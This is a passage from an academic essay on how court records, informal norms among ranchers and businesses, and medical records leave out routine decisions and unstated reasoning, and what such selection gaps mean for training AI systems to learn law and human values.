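Published opinions also leave things out. A judge may apply a rule that seems too familiar to mention. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo et al., 2026) studies such omissions in French civil cases. For example, Article 2274 of the French Civil Code requires courts to presume good faith. A judge can apply it by writing that a growing rent debt does not by itself prove bad faith, and a search for "article 2274" will miss that passage.

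The researchers started with 182,155 decisions from courts of first instance, issued between December 2023 and July 2025. Only 86 of the 164 courts had published any decisions. The researchers split the judges' reasoning into short passages and trained a program to match passages to articles of law, using passages where the judge had named the article but hiding the reference. They then ran the program on other passages that contained no words such as "article" or "code", and dropped any match if the judge had cited that article elsewhere in the decision. This left 40,566 pairs of a passage and an article. OpenAI's o3 model, told to answer "no" when in doubt, judged that the court had applied the article in 4,206 of them.

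From these, the researchers chose 1,015 pairs covering 418 articles. Two legal experts independently judged whether each passage actually applied the article, and a third settled their disagreements. The final labels were 450 yes and 565 no. The first two experts had agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, not much more than chance would produce given how often each said yes.

Many of the experts' disagreements were about whether a passage applied a rule or just reported facts. In one case, a company wanted to stop performing its side of a contract because its electricity had been cut off. Article 1219 allows this only if the other side's failure is serious enough. The judge wrote that the company had not shown that it was permanently without power, so it was not justified in refusing to perform at all. One expert did not think this passage applied the article. The other two recognised that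 the judge was applying the test of seriousness, even though the passage looked like a finding of fact.

The best combination of models classified 77 per cent of the pairs correctly. Among pairs whose correct answer was no, it wrongly marked the passage as applying the article in 14.3 per cent of those on which the experts had disagreed and 8.4 per cent of those on which they had agreed. The disputed pairs accounted for two-thirds of these errors, partly because they made up 56 per cent of all the pairs whose correct answer was no. The models were also badly overconfident on the disputed pairs.

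The study measures how well people and programs can detect unnamed rules, not how common such rules are, and its deliberately difficult sample would be a poor basis for estimating that. How unnamed rules affect value learning depends on the training method. If a developer builds a dataset by pairing each cited article with the facts of the case, the rules that judges take for granted will be underrepresented. Training on the whole text at least includes the passage about the rent debt, so a model may learn the presumption of good faith without ever connecting it to article 2274.

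### The proposal to align AI to law

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that developers should treat law as a coach that shows AI systems what good conduct looks like, as well as an umpire that penalises bad conduct after the event. For example, an AI assistant asked to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, might find that the only good room costs $1,000 because of the Indianapolis 500 race, and have to decide whether to book it or look in the next town. Boeglin points out that the law of agency has long set duties for people who act for others on incomplete instructions. An AI system could learn from those duties even though it is not legally an agent.

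Boeglin gives several reasons for choosing law over a moral theory. Law has a better claim to democratic legitimacy, courts have tested it on real problems, and developers want to avoid liability anyway. The claim that matters most here is that law is unusually easy for AI to learn, and Boeglin supports it by considering three training methods:

- **Supervised learning** needs many approved examples. Statutes, regulations and reported cases supply both general principles and applications, and Boeglin calls law "data rich".
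- **Reinforcement learning** needs graders who agree. Lawyers agree about what is legal more than people agree about what is ethical.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning** infers goals from behaviour. Watching people will not reveal what is ethical, since they often behave badly, but watching judges might reveal what is legal. Boeglin draws on the controversial definition by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., for whom law was a prediction of what courts will do.

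John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) presents democratic lawmaking as an established way to collect people's values, combine them and keep them up to date. Nay has also worked on turning legal materials into pairs of inputs and outputs for training. Nicholas Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) connects alignment with debates in the philosophy of law, including how a judge should apply general principles to a new situation. On this approach, an AI system might use a judge's methods of reasoning even where no existing rule fits.

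Boeglin and Caputo also co-wrote a survey of the field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). The survey calls law a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour, to be combined with other alignment methods, including the written constitutions that some developers use. It accepts that law will sometimes be an incomplete guide, and suggests that methods of legal interpretation could help in new situations. It also describes a line of research that builds collections of past decisions for AI systems to reason from by analogy.

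### Is law as learnable as it looks?

Boeglin is right that no rival moral theory comes with a comparable body of authoritative decisions. More examples reduce random error, but they do not correct a bias in how the examples were selected, as the invented town with its million decisions illustrated. Boeglin's claim that having many examples lowers the chance that a system will generalise wrongly is therefore only partly true. For example, an assistant that books hotels will handle thousands of requests that nobody would ever sue over, but the cases it learned from will mostly be about bookings that went wrong.

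The evidence that lawyers agree has a similar weakness. Boeglin cites figures showing that federal appeal courts uphold more than 90 per cent of the district court decisions they review. This could understate agreement, because people are less likely to appeal when the answer is obvious, or overstate it, because appeal courts defer to trial judges on many questions and may uphold a decision they would not have made. A learner may also not see much of the agreement. The First Circuit's missing rulings were mostly decisions to uphold, and mostly very short. The Supreme Court, whose opinions are the best known, reverses more often than not.

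If an AI learns from judges only to predict how courts will rule, the selection of disputes for trial matters less than it might seem, because court cases are the right population to study. The main task is then to include the unpublished ones. On Holmes's definition, a system that predicted all those rulings would know the law. But Boeglin wants law to guide an assistant's everyday conduct, most of which will never come before a judge. Judges also decide afterwards whether someone must pay or be punished, while the assistant has to choose among many lawful actions.

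Boeglin admits that law often leaves such choices open, but proposes that an AI system can follow the wishes of the person it works for, within the law, since it will usually be working for someone. This is reasonable for a hotel booking, where the user can say how much to spend. It helps less with routine matters, which users often don't think to mention.

Boeglin's argument for learnability does not discuss how cases come to be filed, decided or published, and selection is not among the four objections Boeglin answers. The closest is that law is incomplete, a concern Kolt and colleagues also raise when they call law a lower bound. Incompleteness here means that legal rules do not settle every question, but a court could have a clear rule for a situation and still leave hardly any record of applying it.

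### Statutes, reasonableness and custom

The strongest reply is that case law is only one part of law. Legislatures can pass statutes before any dispute arises, and regulators write rules for the ordinary running of a business. Neither depends on which lawsuits settle. In the United States, every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of rules for sales and other commercial transactions. Many of its provisions are defaults that apply when a contract doesn't address some point, so the parties need not spell out everything they take for granted.

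Courts also use ordinary practice to interpret what people meant. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a court should consider how the parties have carried out the contract so far, if neither objected. If a supplier has delivered on Tuesdays for two years without complaint, that undisputed routine is evidence of what the contract requires.

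"Reasonableness" does something similar on a larger scale. In a thought experiment from AI safety research, someone tells a robot to carry a box across an office as fast as possible, without mentioning that there is a vase in the way. Boeglin argues that an implied duty to act reasonably would require the robot to avoid the vase, and follows Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield in tracing the content of that duty to the rules and institutions around the contract. A robot that knew the doctrine but nothing about offices would still have to learn elsewhere that people value vases and will usually accept a slower delivery to keep one intact.

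The cases that explain reasonableness are themselves a selected group. Boeglin correctly uses two of them to show that common behaviour can be legally unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court found it unreasonable to send out a tugboat without a radio, although most of the industry did not carry them. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court found doctors at fault for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although they had followed local practice. But these cases became well known because the courts rejected the custom. Courts have less to write about when they see nothing wrong with a defendant's ordinary practice, so a system that learned from the leading cases could overestimate how often custom is a bad guide.

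People also sometimes follow customs that differ from the law, and a court's account of a trade may not match what people in that trade do when they have no dispute. Boeglin suggests that developers could supplement legal defaults with industry standards, opinion polls and other information about what people ordinarily want. That would help with the hotel and the vase, but developers would have to collect evidence about ordinary life from outside the courts.

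## Ranchers and business people who settle matters without law

Asking people is one way to find out what the courts miss. In 1982 the law professor Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County, in northern California, to learn what landowners do when a neighbour's cattle get onto their land. The economist Ronald Coase had used a rancher and a farmer, in an example now famous in legal theory, to argue that if bargaining cost nothing, changing who must pay for trespass damage would not change how people used their land. Ellickson wanted to see whether real ranchers and farmers bargained around the law in this way.

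### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Most of the county is "open range", where a cattle owner generally owes nothing if animals wander onto a neighbour's unfenced land, even if the owner was careless. The county's elected board can "close" the range in an area, and owners must then pay for damage their cattle do there even if they were not careless. By 1981 the board had closed 28 areas, so neighbours could live under opposite rules.

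For *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), Ellickson searched court files and conducted 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners and most of the rest with people such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. Ellickson looked for landowners who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or campaigned over closing the range, so they were not a random sample.

In both kinds of range, almost all the residents followed the norm that owners are responsible for what their animals do. One resident compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that someone else's wife had cooked. Under a second norm, victims were expected to put up with minor damage. Someone who finds a stray telephones its owner, who fetches it promptly, apologises and says thank you. If fetching it is a nuisance, the animal may stay for months, eating feed worth perhaps $10 to $100. The largest ranchers Ellickson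 interviewed had never charged or paid for a stray's feed.

Ignorance of the law does not fully explain this behaviour. Of 25 landowners asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, partly because of a recent political fight over a closure. Yet Ellickson found no dispute in which the answer had affected how the neighbours resolved it. (The judges, lawyers and adjusters knew less about the boundaries than the landowners did.)

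The system works because neighbours deal with each other over many things, including water, fences and the volunteer fire department. They keep a rough mental account of who owes whom, and a favour over water can cancel a debt over cattle. Larry Brennan (Ellickson changed the residents' names) lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a rancher, Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn. Brennan refused, partly because he had stacked his hay in the open and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

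When an account gets too far out of balance, residents start with gossip. If that fails, they may drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient for the owner or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime. Some residents, mostly newcomers with small holdings, complained to county officials instead. Claims for money were rare, and in most years nobody in the county filed a lawsuit over trespassing livestock.

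Ellickson found two disputes in the study area in which the victim had turned to a lawyer. In one, Doug Heinz seized three of Ellis's cattle after they broke through his fence, and fed them for three months without telling Ellis. Ellis got them back by promising to pay, then refused to pay the bill. Heinz sued for $750. Ellis sued Heinz for more than $11,000, alleging that Heinz had shot two other cows, which Heinz denied. They settled for $400, which Ellis's insurer paid. In the other dispute, a landowner became convinced that a neighbour had deliberately put cattle on his land and lied about it. Both victims had tried to settle informally first. Other residents described the four people involved as "bad apples" or "odd ducks", so both disputes came from people who did not fit in with local customs.

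### Orders and contracts in Wisconsin

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) draws on Macaulay's interviews with 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and many made machinery. Macaulay warned that the sample could be badly biased.

These companies often had no agreed contract terms. A buyer would send an order form with its conditions printed on the back, and the seller would reply with a form carrying different conditions. A clerk would check that the goods and the price matched, then file both forms. One packaging manufacturer audited a sample of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that, depending on the year, 60 to 75 per cent had produced no agreement on conditions or no binding contract.

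Even when business people had a contract, they departed from it. The law required a buyer who cancelled an order to pay the seller's expenses so far and the profit the seller had expected. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer stopped calling these cancellations breaches of contract after clients objected, because the clients did not think they had done anything wrong.

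If a delivery went wrong, the two sides usually sorted it out by telephone. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers asked had been involved in a contract case that went through trial. Macaulay thought the most common business contract cases in the appeal courts probably involved dealers whose manufacturer had ended their franchise. By then a dealer had no future business with the manufacturer to protect. Someone who learned about commerce from these cases would mostly see relationships that had already failed.

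### Why more court data would not help

In the Priest–Klein model, the same legal standard applies to every dispute, whether the parties settle or go to trial. In Shasta County, neighbours settle by a different standard from the one a court would apply. If every case of cattle wandering onto unfenced open range had gone to court, and every judge had applied the law correctly and published an opinion, the record would be complete. But a learner would conclude from it that the cattle's owner owes the neighbour nothing, and nearly everyone Ellickson interviewed would disagree.

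Reweighting would not help here, and nor would an outside count like the one that corrected the invented town's figures, because neither changes which rule the court applied. Someone has to find out what the neighbours think is right. Court files can contain some evidence of this, since judges sometimes hear testimony about custom, but the outcomes of the cases would still be misleading.

The local norm may not always be the right one for a system to follow. The people who forgave a lost haystack also thought it justified to shoot an animal that kept straying, after warning its owner, and the law against that may be the better guide. Court clerks and insurers confirmed that formal claims were rare, but the evidence for what people thought they owed each other is weaker, because it comes mainly from interviews and the landowners were proud of their restraint.

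The people in each group also expected to deal with one another again. Ellickson found that ranchers with looser and shorter ties to their neighbours were less careful about the norms, and gossip had no effect on Ellis. Strangers in a city may follow quite different norms. That is a good reason not to apply Shasta County's norms everywhere, but it does not make court rulings a better guide to the norms there.

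A more serious objection is that the law may shape private settlements even when nobody goes to court. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) made this argument about divorce. It estimated that couples probably contested fewer than 10 per cent of divorces in court. But each spouse has some idea of what a judge would order, and can refuse anything worse. If the law would give a mother custody and a father two weekends a month, the father might offer money for more time, and the mother could accept or hold out for the court's division. Legal rights therefore serve as "bargaining chips", and court rulings are evidence about the range of deals couples will accept.

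The range can be wide, because parents value time and money differently and often cannot predict what a judge will decide is in a child's best interests. Parents may also bargain by private norms that differ from the law. American courts generally did not let a father stop paying child support because the mother had blocked his visits. Mnookin and Kornhauser noted that many people nevertheless thought support and visits were linked, and that parents could enforce one by withholding the other.

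The law had some indirect influence in Shasta County too. County supervisors could get ranchers to put pressure on a careless neighbour by warning that they might close the range. Ranchers feared a closure mainly because they thought it would weaken their legal position when a car hit one of their cows. Macaulay also noticed that legal rights could affect a negotiation even when nobody mentioned them. The law probably matters most when a lot is at stake and the relationship is ending, as in many divorces, and least in small matters between people who will meet again.

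Later research complicates these findings. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, used historical sources on animal trespass in lands settled by the British, and criticised both Coase and Ellickson for relying on models of rational economic behaviour. Ellickson could be wrong about why neighbours cooperate and still have described their behaviour accurately. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* drew on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, and treated the extent of the law's influence as an open question. Macaulay's findings may not apply to all firms. In another small set of interviews, business people still relied on informal enforcement, but they tailored their contracts, consulted them during the relationship and took legal advice about them.

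### Objectives with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on this tradition, including Macaulay's article, to explain why AI objectives go wrong. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee everything, and writing down even the foreseeable takes effort. Designers leave gaps in an AI system's reward function for the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat these gaps as a normal part of design rather than occasional mistakes.

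People fill the gaps in a contract with what they know about the society around them. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around the vase from the earlier thought experiment because they expect to be blamed for breaking it. No fixed rule about vases would replace this knowledge. If the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people, breaking the vase may be fine, unless it is sacred and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose systems that predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that against taking it. They distinguish this from learning individual preferences. A Shasta rancher, for example, might like free grass but know that his neighbours would object if he took it.

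The proposal depends on good evidence about what communities condemn, and court rulings alone would not provide it in Shasta County. The economics research that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield review also suggests that training too hard on whatever is easy to measure is risky. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect the parts of teaching that tests miss, so a weaker incentive can produce better teaching overall. Similarly, a system trained strongly on recorded decisions might neglect considerations missing from the record.

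### What trivial rules reveal

Much of the evidence about whether a community enforces its norms concerns matters too small for any court. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 and used nine. An AI system watching them to learn how to make a working arrow might drop these practices as useless. But the other villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers and very long arrows, which is evidence that the practices are rules and not just habits.

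The paper's model asks why a group would bother with such rules. A share θ of its members are punishers, who always punish violations, and the rest never do. Members know the rules but not θ. In each interaction, two members meet and a rule applies. One of them is the potential victim and the other a bystander, and an outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains *R* when the outsider obeys and loses *R* otherwise, so the average payoff to a victim is

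$$\theta R - (1-\theta)R = (2\theta - 1)R.$$

If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses anything. Punishers give up a small amount *c* in every interaction to show that they will punish. Anyone can leave the group for a payoff of zero, so if we ignore *c*, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

Members estimate θ from experience. They add one to a number α for each punisher they meet and one to a number β for each non-punisher, and their estimate is α/(α + β). In the simulations, unsure members start with α = 1.2 and β = 0.8, an estimate of 60 per cent. If the first person they meet is a non-punisher, the estimate drops to 40 per cent. If they meet ten people and six are punishers, it stays at 60 per cent, but one more meeting would then change it much less.

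Silly rules let a member have these extra meetings without waiting longer. The model holds the rate of important interactions constant and adds silly ones, so if 90 per cent of interactions are silly, a member meets ten people in the time otherwise needed to meet one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if *c* is zero, the disadvantage of not knowing θ approaches zero as the silly share *d* approaches 100 per cent. In the proof, a member watches $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions and then decides whether to stay. At *d* = 99.99 per cent, that means 100 interactions, of which on average only 0.01 are important, so the member learns a lot about the group at almost no risk.

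They also simulated groups of 100 members, running 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60 per cent of members were punishers but members were unsure of this share, θ, and *c* was low, about 75 per cent of the groups with 90 per cent silly rules survived through 250 important interactions per member. These groups had 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before settling down. When only 40 per cent were punishers, leaving was the better choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up faster. But when members already had a good idea of θ, silly rules only reduced members' payoffs, and groups with many of them were more likely to collapse.

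The result assumes that people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. If the people who police dress codes ignore violence, watching them enforce a dress code reveals little about safety. The model also assumes that members know every rule from the start, so it does not show how a newcomer would learn them. It does suggest that a record of serious disputes omits plentiful, easily gathered evidence about whether a group enforces its norms. A learner also has to tell the two kinds of rule apart. Otherwise it might expect speeding rules to vary between places as much as dress codes do, or break an important rule as readily as a silly one when it cannot follow both.

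*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to simulated agents that learn by trial and error, and found that silly rules helped them learn to enforce and follow rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms to test whether language models can learn a community's rules from its interactions. One kind of norm is an unstated requirement, such as writing more than 400 words, which the model has to infer. The norms are arbitrary so that a model that follows one must have learned it from the community and not from its training text.

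## Medical records

Doctors and nurses have to write something about almost every patient they see, even when nobody disagrees about the treatment. Neighbours in Shasta County had no such duty to record that a cow had eaten some hay. Hospital files therefore contain far more routine decisions than court files do, and they often show what happened to the patient afterwards. A developer who wants an AI system to learn how experienced people decide when nobody objects might reasonably start with hospital files.

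Several research groups have filmed, recorded or shadowed clinicians and compared their observations with the clinicians' notes. Clinicians record routine cases because they have a duty to document them, but their notes often omit the reasons for a decision and sometimes describe things that observers did not see.

### Reasons spoken on the ward round

On a surgical ward round, a senior doctor leads a team from bed to bed while the most junior member usually writes the notes. For *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 of these bedside encounters at two Australian hospitals and split the talk into separate points, which a senior clinician graded. A point was "major" if omitting it from the notes would probably harm the patient's progress or delay discharge, as with a change of diet or a booking for an operation. It was "minor" if it was relevant to care but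 omitting it would do little or no harm. The paper's example is a doctor explaining aloud how they reached a decision.

| | Major points | Minor points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussed at the bedside | 1,230 | 545 |
| Recorded correctly | 832 (67.6%) | 300 (55.0%) |
| Recorded wrongly | 50 (4.1%) | 24 (4.4%) |
| Not recorded | 348 (28.3%) | 221 (40.6%) |

(The paper's abstract says that 32.4 per cent of major points were omitted, but that figure includes the ones recorded wrongly.)

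This evidence that notes lose reasons more often than decisions is indirect, because the study did not count reasons separately and the minor group also included other remarks. Surgeons, junior doctors, academics, scientists and lay people agreed on the definition of "minor" before the study began, so they apparently thought the next clinician could manage without the reasoning. They may well be right, since a trained colleague can often work out why a surgeon ordered a scan. A system learning how surgeons weigh one consideration against another needs the explanation more.

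The loss is modest. Major points had a 72 per cent chance of reaching the notes in some form, and minor points 59 per cent, so major points were about 1.2 times as likely to be recorded. In the invented town, contested decisions were thirty times as likely to be recorded as the others. Minor points made up 31 per cent of the relevant discussion and 27 per cent of what the interns wrote down, so a learner would get roughly the right mix of what the team said.

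Accuracy also varied between interns. The best recorded 88.9 per cent of major points correctly and the worst 35.5 per cent, and more experience did not help. Patients don't choose who writes their notes, so an analyst who knows who wrote each one could correct for some of this variation. Notes that reverse what someone said are harder to correct for. One doctor wanted to take out a urinary drain because every line into the body can cause an infection, but the intern wrote that it should stay in. Another patient said she still felt nauseous, but her notes record that she denied it. Everyone knew they were being filmed, so ordinary notes may be less accurate.

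Medical notes seem especially likely to omit concerns that patients raise themselves. Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, recorded 49 visits to clinics for American military veterans. When the clinician first mentioned a psychosocial issue, such as trouble affording food, 92 per cent of notes covered it, compared with 45 per cent when the patient mentioned it first. For biomedical issues, the figures were 49 and 31 per cent. The percentages are out of all 49 visits, so visits in which nobody raised such an issue may count as complete, which could explain part of the gap. Still, what patients bring up unprompted is some of the best evidence of what they care about, and a system that read only the notes would learn less about that than about what doctors thought to ask.

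### What AI scribes cannot hear

Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note with a language model. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), 17 family doctors around Toronto described their experience with these tools, and the researchers also watched five of them at work. Fourteen of the 17 described scribes leaving out information that the doctor and patient had conveyed without putting it into words. Scribes therefore may not solve the interns' problem, even though they don't get tired or distracted.

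One doctor and a patient with metastatic cancer talked about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. The cancer was the reason for the whole conversation, but neither mentioned it because both knew about it, so it didn't appear in the note. This reporting bias arises because people need to say less the longer they have known each other. Patients also point to where it hurts, and some doctors have learned to name the body part aloud so that the microphone picks it up.

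Doctors also deliberately withhold some of their reasons from patients. One told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only afterwards added in writing that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. "I would never say that to her," the doctor explained. Another waited for patients to leave before telling the scribe to add that they had severe health anxiety. Notes based on the recordings alone would have contained the doctors' decisions and a softened version of their reasons.

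Scribes may also make spoken reasons more common. Some doctors began to explain their thinking aloud so that the scribe would include it in the note, and ten of the 17 thought that talking to the scribe helped patients understand their care. A learner would benefit from these explanations, although they are limited to what a doctor is willing to say in front of the patient. Scribes can also add reasoning that the doctor never did. In one case, a patient mentioned heartburn in passing and the scribe listed it as the main diagnosis. A system trained on such notes would learn partly from another program's guesses about why doctors act.

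The most sensitive conversations may not be recorded at all. Some patients asked for the scribe to be off, and one doctor usually avoided mentioning it in very sensitive appointments with patients who were new to it. The chance of a recording then depends on what the patient has to say, so the data are missing not at random. Huang and colleagues interviewed a small group of volunteers in late 2024, and newer scribes may make fewer mistakes. A scribe with access to the patient's file could presumably get information about the cancer, but it could not get what the doctor was thinking about the lump.

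### Examinations that observers did not see

Notes from American emergency departments usually include a "review of systems", in which the doctor asks about symptoms in up to 14 parts of the body, and a physical examination. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine licensed doctors, still in specialist training, through 180 patient encounters. The doctors thought the study was about how they took histories and examined patients. Three other doctors withdrew their data, citing privacy, after learning that the researchers were checking their notes.

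The typical note covered 14 body systems, while the audio recording supported five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5 per cent of the systems that doctors said they had asked about, counting the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim to have covered all 14. If the phrase is ignored, the share rises to 54.2 per cent. For the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2 per cent of the entries they could check.

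The unconfirmed entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital problems, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region and 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The observers, most of them undergraduates, may have missed some quick checks. But they confirmed all eight ear, nose and throat examinations recorded for patients who had come about those parts, so they could evidently notice such an examination when a doctor did one.

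Payment rules probably explain some of this. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began to tie doctors' payments to what they documented, and electronic records later made it easy to insert ready-made text. The agency announced changes to the requirements for office visits from 2021, so newer notes may contain less padding. The study could not separate these causes, and it covered only nine doctors from one training programme. Other studies found similar problems, however. Weiner and colleagues found something they could not verify in nearly half of the notes they checked. They also cite an earlier project in which actors posing as patients visited 36 doctors and secretly recorded the visits. Across 105 visits, the doctors left 455 findings out of their notes and documented 181 false ones.

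For value learning, a false entry is worse than a missing one. A doctor who doesn't look in the ears of a patient with stomach pain has made a routine decision, and probably a good one, but the false entry records that the ears were examined. The weighting described earlier cannot correct this, because it assumes that the recorded cases are accurate and only their proportions are wrong. A system trained on such notes would greatly overestimate how much emergency doctors value thoroughness, and it might recommend examinations that they would consider a waste of the patient's time.

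### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel attributed poor patient records to organizational reasons rather than to careless or dishonest doctors. His explanation came out of a research project that went badly. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German translation of a chapter from 1967, describes an attempt to find out how a psychiatric clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The team went through 661 case files. They could read the patient's sex directly from 99.5 per cent of them, but occupation from only 39 per cent and education from 35 per cent.

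Reasons were harder to find than events here too. The team had no information about the intake meeting's decision in 8 per cent of cases, or about the reason for turning an applicant away in about 20 per cent. They could nearly always establish when and in what circumstances a patient's contact with the clinic ended. But the files contained so little about why treatment had ended, or what type of treatment staff had recommended, that the team had to drop both questions.

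Garfinkel called these gaps "normal, natural troubles" because they arose from staff following the clinic's ordinary rules, and he expected to find them in other clinics. They arose partly because some information takes longer to collect. A receptionist can see roughly how old someone is, but a work history takes a long interview. Staff also had to collect information for future purposes that nobody could specify, and they valued paperwork less than clinical work. More money for clerks would have helped with some of this, but someone might still have used the file one day to judge the people who wrote it.

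His main claim is that staff put together a file so that, if anyone asks, it can show that the clinic and the patient dealt with each other as they should have. A file can serve this purpose well and still be useless to a sociologist. On this view, an emergency note that lists 14 body systems is a good record of a visit that met the payer's requirements.

*The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) describes how this happens in small steps, drawing partly on months Berg spent on Dutch hospital wards. After a patient has been in hospital for several days, a nurse may skip the blood pressure measurement and copy yesterday's figure. Junior doctors often ask nurses what to prescribe, then fill in the order form as if the doctor had told the nurse what to give. On a cancer ward, doctors spent an evening discussing which antibiotics to give a man with a fever, but the next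 day's summary recorded only that he had started two drugs. The summaries also left out his fears. Berg and Bowker don't think the staff were lying, because a summary has to simplify for the next shift to use it.

A system that learns from experts through order forms would learn that doctors make the decisions and nurses carry them out, and would credit the doctor even when the judgement was the nurse's. If a developer then gave doctors' decisions more weight because of their expertise, some of those decisions would be based on advice from nurses, whom the record treats as assistants.

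### A blood test at four in the morning

Clinicians' notes leave out some of what they know. The medical record still reflects some of this unwritten knowledge, because it shows which tests they ordered and when.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 eligible patients whom two Boston hospitals saw in the year from July 2005. They asked how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted whether a patient would be alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of the tests, simply having an order for the test was associated with whether the patient survived, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were usually less likely to survive, but they were more likely to survive for 22 tests, including the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

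The timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result did. An abnormal white blood cell count, which can be a sign of infection, is normally worse news than a normal one. Yet 85.4 per cent of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with a high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. The researchers compared models that used the result with models that used the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the last test. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and the timing did better than the result for 118 of them.

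Agniel and colleagues conclude that a test ordered at 4 am captures the doctor's "experience, intuition, and assessment", most of which appears nowhere else in the coded data. Timing also reflects routine factors such as clinic hours and whether the patient is already in hospital, and the second of these explained part of the pattern. The models were deliberately simple and the data are two decades old. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that a record can hold tacit judgements, as long as the learner treats the order as a decision and doesn't look only at the test result.

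Filling in missing test results can hide this information from a learner. A common method is to use a plausible value from similar patients. If doctors skip the test because a patient looks well, that value will come from people who looked ill enough to test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) takes a more careful approach, using a prediction model that covers 39 kinds of blood measurement. The paper notes that doctors test more often as the disease gets worse and often order tests because they suspect something. Its method for filling gaps leaves the pattern of testing partly available to the model, and separate analyses measure how much that pattern contributes.

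Doctors' decisions about testing also affect which patients a dataset contains. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results and the days with medication orders for 10,000 patients in the year before they received an anaesthetic. They measured health by the anaesthetist's rating, because it did not depend on how full the record was. The ratings ran from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for someone whose disease is a constant threat to life. With other differences held constant, patients rated 4 had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as patients rated 1, and 6.85 times as many with medication orders.

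By the paper's averages, patients rated 3 or 4 were 30 per cent of the group but accounted for 56 per cent of the days with medication orders. More than half of all patients had no medication orders. Researchers often increase this imbalance by keeping only patients with enough data. Rusanov and colleagues mention one study that had 122,270 eligible patients but sufficient records for only 59.7 per cent of them. A system trained on the fullest charts would encounter few of the decisions in which a doctor looked at a basically healthy person and chose to do nothing.

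### Results that exist only for tested patients

When a doctor doesn't order a test, nobody learns what it would have found. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name, using bail as the main example. A court finds out whether defendants come back for trial only if a judge releases them, so a program has no label to learn from for those kept in jail.

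In medicine, let $x$ be what the chart contains about a patient, $T$ be 1 if the doctor orders a test and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ be 1 if the patient has a blocked artery. The overall risk for patients with the same chart is

$$P(Y{=}1\mid x) = P(Y{=}1\mid x,T{=}1)\,P(T{=}1\mid x) + P(Y{=}1\mid x,T{=}0)\,P(T{=}0\mid x).$$

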